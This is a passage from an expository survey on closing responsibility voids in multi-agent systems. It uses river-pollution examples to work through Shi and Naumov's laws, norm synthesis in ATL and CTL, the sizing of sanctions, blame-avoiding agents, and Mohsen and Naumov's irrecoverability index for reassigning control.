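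Recent work makes the assumption less important. In *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover*, Dinur, Guruswami, Khot and colleagues (2005) had already shown without the conjecture that vertex cover is NP-hard to approximate within *k* − 1 − ε when each loop contains *k* points and *k* is at least 3. In *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover*, Karthik C.S. and Minzer (2026) raise this factor to *k* − ε when *k* is at least 4. They obtained the proofs from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro and rewrote them for human readers.

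Both papers' results carry over to laws through Shi and Naumov's constructions, although neither paper discusses laws. If the new proofs are correct, the bound of |A| − 1 − ε for void-free laws holds without the conjecture when there are five or more agents. Without the conjecture, the factor is about 2.41 instead of 3 for four agents, and about 1.41 instead of 2 for three agents.

The conjecture itself may also have been settled by an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, but that apparently no human had understood it yet. Later that month, 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts from the same release and patched 14 because of sign errors, and that mathematicians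 had not fully confirmed the results.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

A simple method finds a useful law that bans at most |A| times as many actions as necessary. It picks a harmful profile that contains no banned action, bans every action in it, and repeats until no such profile is left. No two of these profiles share an action, so every useful law must ban at least one separate action for each of them, and this method bans at most |A| for each.

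For void-free laws, Shi and Naumov use a vertex-cover algorithm with this kind of guarantee. They run it once for a useful law and once for each action that could become safe, and keep the smallest result. This takes polynomial time, and they prove that the result has at most |A| times as many bans as the minimum.

Their algorithm does slightly better, by an argument they do not give. If a useful law leaves any action lawful, that action is safe, because no lawful profile is harmful. Every void-free law that leaves something lawful therefore has a safe action, so the algorithm could find the smallest such law without the separate run for useful laws. Each loop in the remaining runs contains at most |A| − 1 actions, since the safe action is left out, and the guarantee improves to |A| − 1. If the smallest law bans everything, it is the law that the designer started with, and the algorithm returns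 nothing larger. The improved guarantee matches the hardness result almost exactly. It also makes two agents an easy case, because each loop contains a single action, leaving no choice about what to ban.

A guarantee of |A| − 1 is still poor when there are many agents. Given the six-ban law from the three-day example, the simple method also finds no smaller useful law and returns all six bans. Dropping unnecessary bans one at a time then reduces the law to three, so it makes sense to finish with this step even though it can't guarantee a minimum.

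The number of bans may not be the right measure, since forbidding a factory from dumping on its busiest day costs more than forbidding it on a quiet one. Shi and Naumov note that existing vertex-cover algorithms can weight actions differently. Polynomial time is also a limited guarantee, because it is relative to the size of a list of all the harmful profiles. With 20 agents and two actions each, that list could have about a million entries.

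### Scapegoats and shared bans

A law can satisfy the definitions and still be absurd. In the river example, suppose the designer bans both "A dumps" and "A holds back". Every profile contains one of these actions, so the law is useful, and it has no more bans than the sensible law against dumping. But A cannot obey it. The law closes the void by making A legally responsible whenever the fish die, whatever A does, while B remains free to dump.

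The model permits this because it allows a law to leave an agent with no lawful actions. Shi and Naumov argue that in most real situations, every agent has some default action that avoids the harm. In their approach, the designer can start with a law that allows only these defaults and then remove bans from it. Removing bans never makes a lawful action unlawful, so each agent always has at least one way to obey. The six-ban law for the three factories is one such starting point, as is a ban on dumping for both factories in the river example.

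A milder form of the problem remains, because legal responsibility depends only on whether an agent broke the law, not on whether the breach contributed to the harm. An agent that breaks an irrelevant ban is therefore responsible for a harm it had nothing to do with. Removing unnecessary bans makes this less likely, which is a good reason to look for small laws.

The laws also apply to all agents alike, so the designer cannot forbid an action to one agent and allow it to another. Shi and Naumov consider this a form of fairness, but it can make repair impossible in practice. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails, and harm occurs if they choose the same side. The only useful law, which is also the only void-free one, bans both heads and tails, so neither player can obey it. If a law allowed heads, for example, both players could lawfully choose heads, and neither would have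 a safe action.

The proposed solution is to treat "player 1 chooses heads" and "player 2 chooses heads" as different actions. The designer can then forbid heads to one player and tails to the other, much as a traffic light stops cars on one road while those on the other move. If the aim is only to close the void, one ban is enough, because once player 1 may not choose heads, player 2 can safely choose it.

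The three-day example also depends on separate labels for each factory's actions. If all three factories shared the action "dump on day 1", the only void-free law would ban dumping on every day, but each factory has to dump on one of them. Closing the void in this example therefore requires treating similar factories differently, and the theory does not determine which of them should bear the burden. A government could perhaps rotate the bans each cycle.

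### Incentives and timing

The model contains no payoffs, so it cannot predict whether anyone will obey a law or use a safe action. This matters especially when a law is void-free but not useful. If the law forbids only A from dumping, B may dump to save money without breaking the law. The designer can identify B as the factory that could have saved the fish, but a penalty for breaking the law would not apply to B. Making such a penalty work and setting its size are part of designing sanctions.

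One-shot games also rule out bans that depend on earlier actions, which a law for a sequential design can include. If A moves first and B sees A's choice, the law need only forbid B from dumping *after A has held back*. A can then save the fish by holding back, so A is responsible if it dumps, and B is legally responsible if it dumps after A has held back. B may still dump after A has dumped, when the fish will die anyway. A flat ban on dumping by B would close the same void, but it would remove that freedom without helping the river.

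## How are norms, obligations and sanctions designed for systems that act over many steps?

A norm is a rule whose requirements depend on the situation. A simple example is a ban on dumping that binds B only after A has held back. In a system that runs for thousands of steps, a designer can't write such rules by tracing every path by hand. Norm synthesis automates this work. The designer supplies a model of the system and a formula stating a goal, and a program searches for restrictions on the agents' actions under which the goal holds, or reports that none exist.

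### From traffic laws to goal formulas

In the first formal work of this kind, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wrote traffic laws for robots that move around an *n* by *n* grid. One law sends the robots along a coarse network of lanes and fixes their route inside each block. If every robot obeys, none collide, and when the robots are few relative to the grid, a trip that would take a robot *n* steps alone on the grid takes at most about 3*n*. Another law accommodates far more robots by sending them all around the same circuit, but a robot with several errands may need more than one lap.

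In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which bans action *a* in every state where φ is true. The designer marks some states as "focal". A law succeeds if every agent can plan a route from any focal state to any other that works whatever the other agents lawfully do. This is the same kind of guarantee as a lawful safe action. Shoham and Tennenholtz also note that a stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions of its own. In the river example, a ban on dumping by A gives B a way to save the fish, but a ban on holding back takes it away again. Deciding whether a successful law exists is NP-complete, so a program can check a proposed law quickly, but finding one can be hard.

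Later work allowed the goal to be any formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), rather than a fixed one. In this logic, ⟨⟨B⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents B has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. In 2007, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge reduced synthesis to ATL model checking, the standard procedure for testing whether a formula is true in a model, according to *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022).

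*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows ATL formulas in the laws as well as in the goal, so a law can depend on what the agents are able to do. The procedure takes a model, a starting state and a goal formula with blanks for one or more laws, and returns either laws that fill the blanks or "no". The problem is still NP-complete.

Galimullin and Kuijer's laws can describe the sequential river, though they do not discuss this case. One law allows B to dump only where B has no strategy that saves the fish, which is the ban that binds B only after A has held back. A second law allows A to dump only where A has no strategy that saves the fish, and its condition is tested with B's law already in force. A can then save the fish by holding back, so A may not dump either. The order matters because if we tested A's condition before B's law took effect, A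 would have no such strategy and could lawfully dump. Galimullin and Kuijer have an operation that applies one law after another in this way.

They also assume that a law always leaves each agent at least one permitted action. If it forbids everything an agent could do in some state, it does not apply to that agent in that state. This rules out the scapegoat law that bans A from both dumping and holding back.

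### Norms with memory

Some goals require a rule that depends on past events. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) describe a producer that can serve one customer at a time and two customers who keep ordering. Whenever both are waiting, a rule based only on the current state can forbid serving one customer, forbid serving the other, or forbid neither. Either ban means that one customer is never served, and without a ban the producer may pick the same customer every time. A norm that tracks whose turn it is solves the problem.

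Huang and colleagues express goals as formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), which can require that something happens on some path or on all paths. Norm synthesis is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time, and the norm may need exponentially many internal states.

Alechina and colleagues combine norms that have memory with goals about what agents are able to do, written in ATL\*, a more expressive version of ATL. Their norms are small machines that read the state of the world at each step and output a list of banned actions for each agent. In one example, agent 2 can interrupt agent 1 with a request, and the goal is to let agent 1 rest for two steps after any work. The norm counts steps and bans agent 2 from making requests during the two steps after work occurs.

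The method finds such a norm by adding an imaginary agent whose only moves are to ban other agents' actions. A strategy for this agent amounts to a norm, so a program that can search for strategies can also search for norms. This search takes up to doubly exponential time if the goal is to ensure that a group can achieve something, such as ambulances parking in their own spaces. It can take triply exponential time if the goal is to prevent a group from being able to achieve something, such as young offenders organising a road race.

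A new norm may also prevent an old goal from being met. A general ban on fast driving would stop the road race but also slow the ambulances. Alechina and colleagues therefore suggest adding the old goals to the new one before the search. They also study the opposite repair, in which a program removes existing norms until the goal holds. This could resolve the case in which two regulators' rules together required B to dump.

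| Work | Goal | What the program returns | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz | Every agent can get from any focal state to any other | Bans that depend on the current state | NP-complete |
| Galimullin and Kuijer | A formula in an extension of ATL | Bans that depend on what agents can achieve | NP-complete |
| Huang and colleagues | A CTL formula | Bans on joint actions, with memory | EXPTIME-complete |
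| Alechina and colleagues | An ATL\* formula | Bans on each agent's actions, with memory | Up to 2-EXPTIME (abilities) or 3-EXPTIME (inabilities) |

All four take a model of the system as input. Related logics describe changes other than bans. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) extends ATL to verify and synthesise modifications of a system, and *I Would If I Could* (2026) relates a logic of this family to social laws.

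### Writing "no void" as a goal

The examples in these works concern robots that reach destinations, customers who get served and ambulances that can park. None of the works uses the absence of voids as its goal, but that goal is easy to write. The following formula is derived from the definitions given earlier.

Let *h* mean that the harm has happened, and let *P* mean that at least one agent can guarantee that it never will:

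P = ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬h ∨ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩□¬h ∨ … ∨ ⟨⟨n⟩⟩□¬h

The box □ means "always from now on". A path ends in a void if the harm occurs and *P* was false at every point before it. With U for "until" and Ag for the set of all agents, a design has no void exactly when

¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩(¬P U h)

is true at the start. In words, the agents cannot together produce a path on which nobody ever has the power to prevent the harm and then the harm occurs.

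If we delete the banned actions before testing the formula, we are testing what agents can guarantee as long as the others obey. Lawbreakers are legally responsible anyway, so the formula then means that the law is void-free. Shi and Naumov's lemma states that, in a game with a single simultaneous move, the formula is true if the harm cannot lawfully occur or some agent has a lawful safe action.

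The formula is ordinary ATL, so the methods of Galimullin and Kuijer and of Alechina and colleagues can both handle it. CTL cannot express it directly, because CTL describes paths rather than what a particular agent can guarantee. For epistemic responsibility, the formula would also have to express that the agent *knew* which strategy would work, which requires a logic with knowledge operators.

The formula alone is not enough, because a program can satisfy it by leaving the agents no choices. If the system has even one harmless path, the program can ban every departure from it, so the harm cannot lawfully occur and there is no void. The designer also needs to specify what the agents should remain able to do. In the river example with 20 kg at each factory, the goal could be "no void, and B can still dump". Banning both factories from dumping no longer meets this goal, and neither does forcing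 A to dump, since nobody could then save the fish. Banning only A from dumping meets it.

### Turning a power into a duty

A void-free law may still permit the harm, as that law does. The designer can fix this by adding an obligation, which bans every alternative to the required action. If the law requires an agent to take a safe action that is lawfully available to it, the harm cannot occur while everyone obeys, so the law is useful as well as void-free.

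In the two-factory example, the original law bans A from dumping, and B's safe action is to hold back. Obliging B to hold back bans it from dumping too, which gives the two-ban law from the previous section. B is still responsible if it dumps while A holds back, but now because it broke the law.

An obligation can restrict agents much more than this. In the example of the three factories that must each dump on one of three days, suppose the law only bans A from day 1. Day 1 is then safe for B, so we oblige B to use it, which amounts to banning B from days 2 and 3. The number of lawful plans falls from 18 to 6, although only two of the 12 lost plans would have killed the fish. The useful law that bans each factory from a different day also has three bans, but it leaves eight plans, all harmless.

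An obligation that applies only when it is needed may restrict agents far less than a fixed ban. If the factories choose in order, with C last and aware of what A and B have picked, C can always avoid a day that the other two share. The design then has no responsibility void, even without a law. The designer can oblige C to avoid a shared day and leave C free whenever A and B have picked different days. This obligation rules out the three harmful plans and keeps all 24 harmless ones.

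When a system acts over many steps, an obligation to bring something about needs a deadline. If a factory must clean its tank "eventually", it never breaks the rule, because it can always clean the tank later. If the deadline is Friday, an inspector can tell on Saturday whether the factory is legally responsible. Alechina and colleagues describe a common format for prohibitions that specifies when the rule starts and stops applying, what it forbids, and what sanction follows a breach.

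### Blocking a violation or punishing it

A designer can implement a norm by *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, or by *enforcement*, which penalises them. A computer system that lets in only authorised users is an example of regimentation, and a speeding fine is an example of enforcement.

The choice affects who is responsible. If the designer welds A's outlet shut, A cannot dump, and B can guarantee the fish's survival by holding back. B is then responsible for any harm under the plain counterfactual test, without assuming that anyone obeys. If the designer forbids A to dump under threat of a fine, A can still kill the fish whatever B does. The ban removes the responsibility void only because A becomes legally responsible by breaking the ban.

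Regimentation is more reliable than sanctions when it works, but it also blocks exceptions that nobody foresaw. A speed limiter built into an ambulance prevents the driver from speeding even in an emergency, whereas a fine lets the driver speed and justify it later.

Norms that apply to combinations of actions can make it hard to hold any single agent responsible. Huang and colleagues ban joint actions, and according to Alechina and colleagues, Bulling and Dastani (2016) do too. For the three factories, a designer could ban only the three plans in which all of them dump on the same day. This permits every harmless plan, which is an advantage over any law with separate bans for each factory. But if all three dump on day 1, the group has broken the law although no factory's own action was unlawful, so the responsibility void remains.

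If the designer regiments the joint ban instead, they must also specify what happens when all three factories try to dump together. In Bulling and Dastani's model, a blocked combination leaves the system in the same state, so the factories would have to choose again. Alechina and colleagues avoid this problem by banning only individual actions, which is also better if the designer wants to know who broke the law.

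### How large must a fine be?

Early work on social laws assumed that agents obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different people design the agents, some of these laws may be irrational to follow. Sanctions can make it rational to follow them.

Suppose a factory saves 5 by dumping illegally, and inspectors catch it half the time. With a fine of F, dumping earns the factory 5 − F/2 on average, and not dumping earns it nothing. Dumping is the worse choice when 5 − F/2 < 0, so the fine must exceed 10 to deter it. In general, the fine must exceed the saving divided by the chance of detection.

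The calculation assumes that the factory cares only about its average profit, that it can pay, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent factory. Relaxing these assumptions makes deterrence harder:

- If the factory can pay at most 8, a larger fine has no further effect, and inspectors must catch more than 62.5% of dumping instead.
- If inspectors also wrongly fine a factory that holds back one time in ten, the fine must exceed 5/(0.5 − 0.1) = 12.5. If they accuse the innocent as often as the guilty, no fine works.
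- If the factory can halve its chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed 20 to deter a concealed dump. At a fine of 12, concealment turns dumping from a loss of 1 into a gain of 2 before the cost of hiding it.

A designer who doesn't know how much the factory saves by dumping could start with a small fine and raise it while violations continue. But inspectors record only the violations they detect, and a higher fine also gives the factory more reason to hide its dumping. Recorded violations may fall because the factory has stopped dumping or because it has become better at hiding it, so the designer should also monitor the condition of the fish.

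Missed violations can make an investigator blame the wrong agent, even when the design has no responsibility void. Suppose both factories dump under the law that bans only A from dumping, and the inspectors miss A's illegal load but see B's lawful one. Their records show that only B dumped, which makes B counterfactually responsible, although A broke the law and is the only one responsible.

### One good equilibrium or only good ones

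When a system has several agents, the effect of fining one depends on what the others do. Alechina and colleagues describe how Bulling and Dastani's norm-based mechanism design addresses this. Each agent has a list of temporal formulas, with a number for how much it values each one. The designer knows these preferences and looks at the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. A norm *weakly implements* a goal if at least one equilibrium satisfies the goal, and *strongly implements* it if all equilibria do.

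A river example, which is not from the paper, shows why the difference matters. Suppose each factory holds 20 kg of pollutant and saves 5 by dumping it. The regulator notices dead fish half the time but can't tell whose pollutant killed them, so it fines both factories 12.

If both factories hold back, neither wants to change, because a factory that dumped alone would save 5 but lose 6 on average. If both dump, they also have no reason to change, because the fish will die whatever one factory does. Each factory faces the same expected fine either way, and dumping saves it 5. Both situations are equilibria, and raising the fine doesn't remove the one where both dump, so the collective fine implements the survival of the fish weakly but not strongly.

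A fine of 12 on each factory caught dumping, with the same chance of detection, leaves only the good equilibrium, because each factory then does better by holding back no matter what the other does. This is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to prefer norms that target individual agents.

Such guarantees are hard to compute. Deciding whether any norm weakly implements a goal is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP. For strong implementation, the problem is at the third level. Roughly, the program has to find a norm and then reason about every way agents might deviate from it.

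### Paying agents to accept a law

Bulling and Dastani assume that the designer knows what every agent wants. If the designer instead has to ask each factory how much a ban would cost it, a factory that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) treat the problem as an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents.

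The designer assigns a value to each of several ATL formulas, and each agent reports its cost per banned action. The mechanism picks a law and pays the agents so that none can expect to gain by misreporting or lose by taking part. Within these constraints, it maximises the designer's expected profit, which is the value of the formulas that become true minus the payments.

"No void" could be one of the formulas, although Wu and colleagues do not suggest it. A regulator might value the absence of a void at 6 and making the harm impossible under the law at a further 3. Suppose a ban costs A 2 and B 4. If the regulator knew these costs and paid exactly that much, banning only A would yield 6 − 2 = 4, and banning both would yield 9 − 6 = 3. It would therefore ban only A and tolerate the remaining risk. If B's cost fell to 1, banning both would be better. In the real auction, the regulator generally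 has to pay more than the true costs, because agents would otherwise gain by overstating them.

Choosing the law is a hard optimisation problem, but Wu and colleagues show how to translate it into integer linear programming, for which mature software exists. Their cost model is crude because every ban on the same agent costs that agent the same amount, so a ban costs a factory as much on its quietest day as on its busiest. The model also removes the restricted actions once the law is in place, so it can't represent an agent that takes the money and still dumps at night.

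In *Social laws anti social behaviour*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge study what each agent can achieve when some agents obey the social laws and others break them.

An agent may also break a norm because it can't tell what the norm requires. Huang and colleagues describe a new customer who joins the producer's system without knowing whether it serves customers in a fixed rotation or in order of request. In some cases both norms produce the same observations, so the newcomer can never find out which is in force. If it can cancel and repeat its requests, it can tell the norms apart by watching who gets served in between. A program can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will recognise the norm no matter how it behaves. Checking whether there is any way for it to behave that would let it recognise the norm is PSPACE-complete, and so probably much harder. A designer who intends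 to hold agents legally responsible should make sure that they can recognise the norm, because otherwise they can plead ignorance.

### Do sanctions close voids?

A fine changes how attractive an action is but leaves the responsibility void the same size, because the agents still have the same actions, with the same effects on the fish. In the counterfactual test, "whatever the others did" includes even foolish or ruinously expensive actions. If dead fish bring a fine of a million but dumping isn't banned, neither A nor B can stop the other from killing the fish.

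Sanctions seem to close the responsibility void, probably because they often come with a ban. The ban, not the sanction, makes a lawbreaker legally responsible, even if the fine is zero. The sanction helps by making the harm less likely.

One could object that the test is too strict. If dumping would be irrational for A, B can rely on A to hold back, so B has an effective way to save the fish. We could replace "whatever the others did" with "whatever the others would sensibly do". Under the individual fine of 12, both factories then have a safe action and the void disappears.

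But this only helps while the predictions hold. If both factories act sensibly, neither dumps and there is no harm to explain. If the fish do die, at least one factory has acted against the prediction, perhaps because dumping saved it 50 rather than 5. The other factory's supposed guarantee then did not hold in the very case an investigator has to judge. A designer can reasonably use sanctions to reduce the number of harms, but should use bans or other repairs to make sure someone is responsible for the ones that remain.

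### Agents that anticipate blame

Agents may also respond to the prospect of blame. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) study an agent that considers what it might later be responsible for when it chooses a strategy. Under their test, which is milder than the counterfactual one, an agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided that outcome given what the others actually did. They also let agents offer excuses, so an agent is "liable" only if the strategy that would have avoided the outcome was at least as good as its own against everything the others might have done.

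For example, A has 20 kg and ranks saving the fish above production. A dumps, B holds back, and the fish die. A is passively responsible because holding back would have saved them. But A has an excuse, because if B had dumped, holding back would have sacrificed A's production without saving the fish.

The excuse doesn't make dumping a good choice, because dumping risks the fish, which A values most, while holding back risks only some production. Parker and colleagues prove that the strategies that minimise both kinds of anticipated responsibility are exactly the undominated strategies that minimise regret. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved given the others' behaviour. An agent built to avoid blame in this sense would hold back without any fine, provided it ranks the fish first.

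An agent trying to avoid blame may also give up its power to prevent the harm. In the river example with 20 kg at A and 10 kg at B, A alone is responsible if the fish die. If A sends 5 kg to B, each factory holds 15 kg, which is just enough to kill the fish. Neither factory can now guarantee that they survive, so nobody is responsible if they die. B has no reason to refuse the delivery on grounds of blame, because it isn't responsible either before or after. The river is in more danger, because both factories must now hold back, whereas before it was enough for A to do so. The heavier the penalty for being responsible, the more A gains from the transfer.

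A escapes responsibility if the game starts after the delivery, and then no one is responsible for the harm. If the game includes the delivery as a move, A is still responsible, because it could have kept its 20 kg at the outset and not dumped them, just as the dean remains responsible after passing a file to the committee. A designer who attaches penalties to responsibility should therefore model the transfers of stock, tasks and authority that agents can arrange among themselves, or forbid those that leave nobody able to prevent the harm.

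## Can reassigning control or abilities close a void?

Changing who holds what can open a void, as it does when A sends 5 kg of its pollutant to B, but it can also close one. If a single company buys both factories in the original river example, it can save the fish by holding back pollutant at both, so it is responsible whenever they die. The company has the same choices as the two factories had, with the same effects, and the repair needs no new law or fine.

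Mohsen and Naumov study when reassigning decisions is enough to close a void. They keep a design's decisions, options and outcomes the same and change only who makes each decision.

### Which factories should merge?

In their three-lake example, F1 can dump in Lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in A or C. As before, harm occurs if any lake receives two loads. This time the factories choose in order, starting with F1, and each sees the earlier choices.

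F3 can save all the fish by using C if F1 uses A and F2 uses B, or by using A if F1 uses B and F2 uses C. Otherwise, F1 and F2 have either both used B or taken A and C, the only lakes F3 can reach. The fish then die whatever F3 does, and neither F1 nor F2 could have guaranteed their survival. Four of the six harmful outcomes are therefore in the void.

Suppose one company buys F1 and F2. It can now make sure that the fish in Lake B die, but it cannot make sure that all the fish live, because wherever it dumps its two loads, F3 can add a third to a lake that already has one. The void still contains the same four outcomes.

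If the company buys F2 and F3 instead, the void disappears. When F1 uses A, the company sends F2 to B and F3 to C. When F1 uses B, it sends F2 to C and F3 to A. The company can always save the fish, so it is responsible for all six harmful outcomes. Merging F1 and F3, which Mohsen and Naumov do not discuss, would not close the void, because F2 moves between them and can still make the harm inevitable.

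The successful merger depends on the merged company seeing what F1 has done. If all the factories choose simultaneously, merging two is not enough. Even if the merged company puts its two loads in different lakes, the third factory can always reach at least one of those lakes. One company would have to own all three factories.

### The irrecoverability index

Trying mergers one by one is slow in a larger system, so Mohsen and Naumov give an algorithm. They represent a design as a graph whose points are decisions and endings, with arrows from each decision to whatever can come next. Some endings are harmful. An agent's control set is the set of decisions it makes, and no two control sets overlap. A repair may change the control sets but not the graph.

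The goal is k-oversight, which means that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harm that can occur. One-oversight is the same as having no void. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the harmful endings. Add every decision whose options all lead into the set, and repeat until there are no more to add. The result, X0, contains the points from which harm is inevitable.
2. Add every decision with at least one option that leads into X0. Then add any decisions whose options now all lead into the set, as before. The result is X1.
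3. Build X2 from X1 in the same way, and continue until the set stops growing.
4. Give each point an *irrecoverability index*, which is the number of the first set that contains it. A point that never enters any set has index ∞.
5. Look at the index of the starting point, or the lowest one if there are several. If it is less than *k*, no redistribution achieves k-oversight. Otherwise, agent 1 receives the decisions with index 1, agent 2 those with index 2, and so on up to agent *k*. Anyone can have the remaining decisions.

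When the two factories have 20 kg each and A chooses first, the harmful endings are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). These endings are in X0, and so is B's decision after A has dumped, because both of B's options leave the fish dead. A's decision and B's decision after A has held back enter X1, because each has an option, dumping, that leads into X0. The harmless ending (0,0) enters no set.

The process starts with A's decision, which has index 1. The designer can therefore divide the decisions to get one-oversight, but no division gives two-oversight. To close the void, a single agent must make both A's decision and the decision B faces if A holds back. B can keep its decision for the case where A has dumped, since it no longer matters by then.

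With 10 kg at each factory, only (1,1) is harmful. B's decision after A has dumped has index 1, because B can still save the fish. A's decision has index 2, because one option leads to B's decision and the other leads to safety. The algorithm assigns A's decision to agent 2 and B's decision to agent 1, which matches the existing division between the factories.

These examples suggest that the index is the smallest number of mistakes that separate a point from the harm, where a mistake is any move that lowers the index. Mohsen and Naumov do not spell out this interpretation. With 20 kg at each factory, one mistake is enough to kill the fish, and with 10 kg it takes two.

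### Why *k* agents are enough

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any distribution of control achieves k-oversight, some distribution among just k agents does too. They also prove that an algorithm can find such a distribution, or determine that none exists, in polynomial time.

The construction works because a single move lowers the index by at most one, and every decision has at least one option that does not lower it. Suppose that the starting point has an index of at least *k* and that each agent *i* controls the decisions with index *i*. Agent *i* can plan never to choose an option that lowers the index. Any path to harm must descend to 0 one step at a time, so it must include a move from *i* to *i* − 1. Agent *i* makes that move, and its plan rules it out. Each of the *k* agents therefore had a plan available from the start that would have prevented the harm.

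No other distribution can do better. For any distribution, each point can be assigned the smallest number of responsible agents on any path from that point to a harm. This number has the same two properties as the index. When an agent moves, only that agent can lose its guarantee, and it can keep the guarantee by following its plan. Mohsen and Naumov prove that no number with these properties that is 0 at the harmful endings can exceed the irrecoverability index. So if some distribution among a hundred agents achieves *k*-oversight, the starting index must be at least *k*, and the construction needs only *k* agents.

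The algorithm can assign more decisions than necessary. The proof uses only moves from index *i* to index *i* − 1, so agent *i* needs only the decisions where such a move is available. In the three-lake example, F1's decision has index 1, but both options lead to other points with index 1. F1 can therefore stay independent, and the repair merges only F2 and F3.

For *k* = 1, the result implies that a repair exists whenever harm is not inevitable at the start, because the starting point then lies outside X0 and has an index of at least 1. If harm is inevitable, no redistribution can help. The designer can repair any avoidable harm by giving one agent every decision, so the useful question is how little control has to move.

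This is less demanding than the elected-dictatorship theorem. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that theorem for designs where someone must be responsible for good outcomes as well as harms.

Loops can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose an operator can either release a toxic gas or wait, and waiting leads back to the same decision. The only ending is harmful, but under the definitions waiting forever is a strategy that avoids harm, so the index is 1 and the design has no void. If the tank will eventually burst, the designer needs to include that in the graph.

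### Six factories

Mohsen and Naumov illustrate two-oversight with six factories, which dump in order from F1 to F6. F4 can reach the same lakes as F1, F5 the same lakes as F2, and F6 the same lakes as F3. It now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. The company worries that the single AI agent controlling the factories may be unreliable, so it divides control among three agents. Red controls F1 and F4, Amber controls F2 and F5, and Green controls F3 and F6.

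After the first three factories have dumped, either each lake has one load or one lake has two. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake. If each lake has one load, none can end up with more than three, so the fish are safe. If one lake has two loads, its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it dump there. Those factories belong to different agents, and either agent could have saved the fish by dumping in the other lake its factory can reach, so both are responsible.

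By the first theorem, two agents should be enough for two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov give F1, F2 and F3 to one agent and F4, F5 and F6 to another. Either agent can save the fish by putting one of its loads in each lake, because the other agent can add at most two loads to any lake.

The example allows even more oversight than this. If we run the algorithm on it, the starting point has index 3, so three-oversight is possible. The company can achieve it by pairing the factories differently, with one agent for F1 and F5, another for F2 and F6, and a third for F3 and F4. All three agents are then responsible for every harm:

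| Lake where the fish die | Agents that could have stopped it near the end | What the third agent could have done earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A | those with F4 and F6 | send F1 to B, then keep F5 out of any lake with two loads |
| B | those with F4 and F5 | send F2 to C, then keep F6 out of C if F3 also used it |
| C | those with F5 and F6 | send F3 to A, then keep F4 out of A if F1 also used it |

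Each agent still controls two factories, but every harm now has three responsible agents instead of two. The algorithm would not produce this arrangement, because it assigns decisions by index. It would put F5 under agent 1 when Lake B has two loads and under agent 2 when Lake C does. That satisfies the theorem, but most companies would probably prefer a fixed operator for each factory.

### What the reassignment costs

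Closing a void by reassigning control often means concentrating control. The clemency example has the same structure as the river with 20 kg at each factory. If the harm is the execution of an innocent prisoner, the board's decision has index 1. To close the void, one agent must control both that decision and the governor's decision after the board has supported the petition. As with the two missile officers, this may defeat the purpose of having two decision-makers.

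The model also assumes that whoever is given a decision can carry it out. A company that buys a factory gets its valves and staff, but a governor who takes over the board's work does not get its time or expertise. The new decision-maker must also know what has already happened. Purple (Mohsen and Naumov's name for the company that owns F2 and F3) can save the fish only if it knows which lake F1 has used. Centralised control can slow a system down, and van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge point out in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (2014) that human organisations transfer power partly to avoid bottlenecks.

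Mohsen and Naumov's theorems do not cover restrictions on who can make which decisions. A designer can still quickly test a particular proposal with the "no void" formula from the section on norms.

As with laws, a polynomial-time guarantee helps little if the input is huge. The tree for six factories has 64 endings, and a tree for 30 would have over a billion. Merging situations in which the same factory moves next and the lakes hold the same loads can make the graph much smaller. Mohsen and Naumov's results allow this because they do not require the graph to be a tree.

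### Several responsible agents or only one?

Two-oversight guarantees diffusion of responsibility whenever harm occurs. Naumov and Tao regard this as a defect, while Mohsen and Naumov regard it as a safeguard. After a collision between two self-driving cars, for example, the developers and owners of each car can blame the other side. But if *k* + 1 agents are responsible for every harm and at most *k* of them are malicious, at least one non-malicious agent could have prevented it.

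A designer who wants exactly one responsible agent can merge control further. If one company owns both factories with 10 kg, it alone is responsible when the fish die. Jiang and Naumov note that, more generally, a single decision-maker avoids both voids and diffusion. Having agents take turns instead of choosing simultaneously is not enough, because those that could each prevent the harm before still can.

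Which to prefer depends partly on how agents behave when they know that others can step in. Suppose a single controller fails to prevent the harm 10% of the time. If two controllers fail independently at that rate, and either can prevent the harm alone, the harm occurs only 1% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is there (the bystander effect) and fails 40% of the time, the harm occurs 16% of the time, more often than with one controller. The second controller stops helping once each fails about 32% of the time (the square root of 10%), which is more than triple the original rate. If the controllers tend to fail in the same situations, a smaller increase is enough to cancel the benefit.

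Mohsen and Naumov's construction also makes it harder for agents to shift blame to each other. Every path to harm contains a move by agent *i* that lowers the index from *i* to *i* − 1, so an investigator can point to a specific mistake by each agent, although this doesn't determine how to divide the damages. When the harm is irreversible, the extra protection seems worth some argument about blame afterwards. For minor harms, a single responsible agent may be better. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could vary *k* with the severity of the harm.

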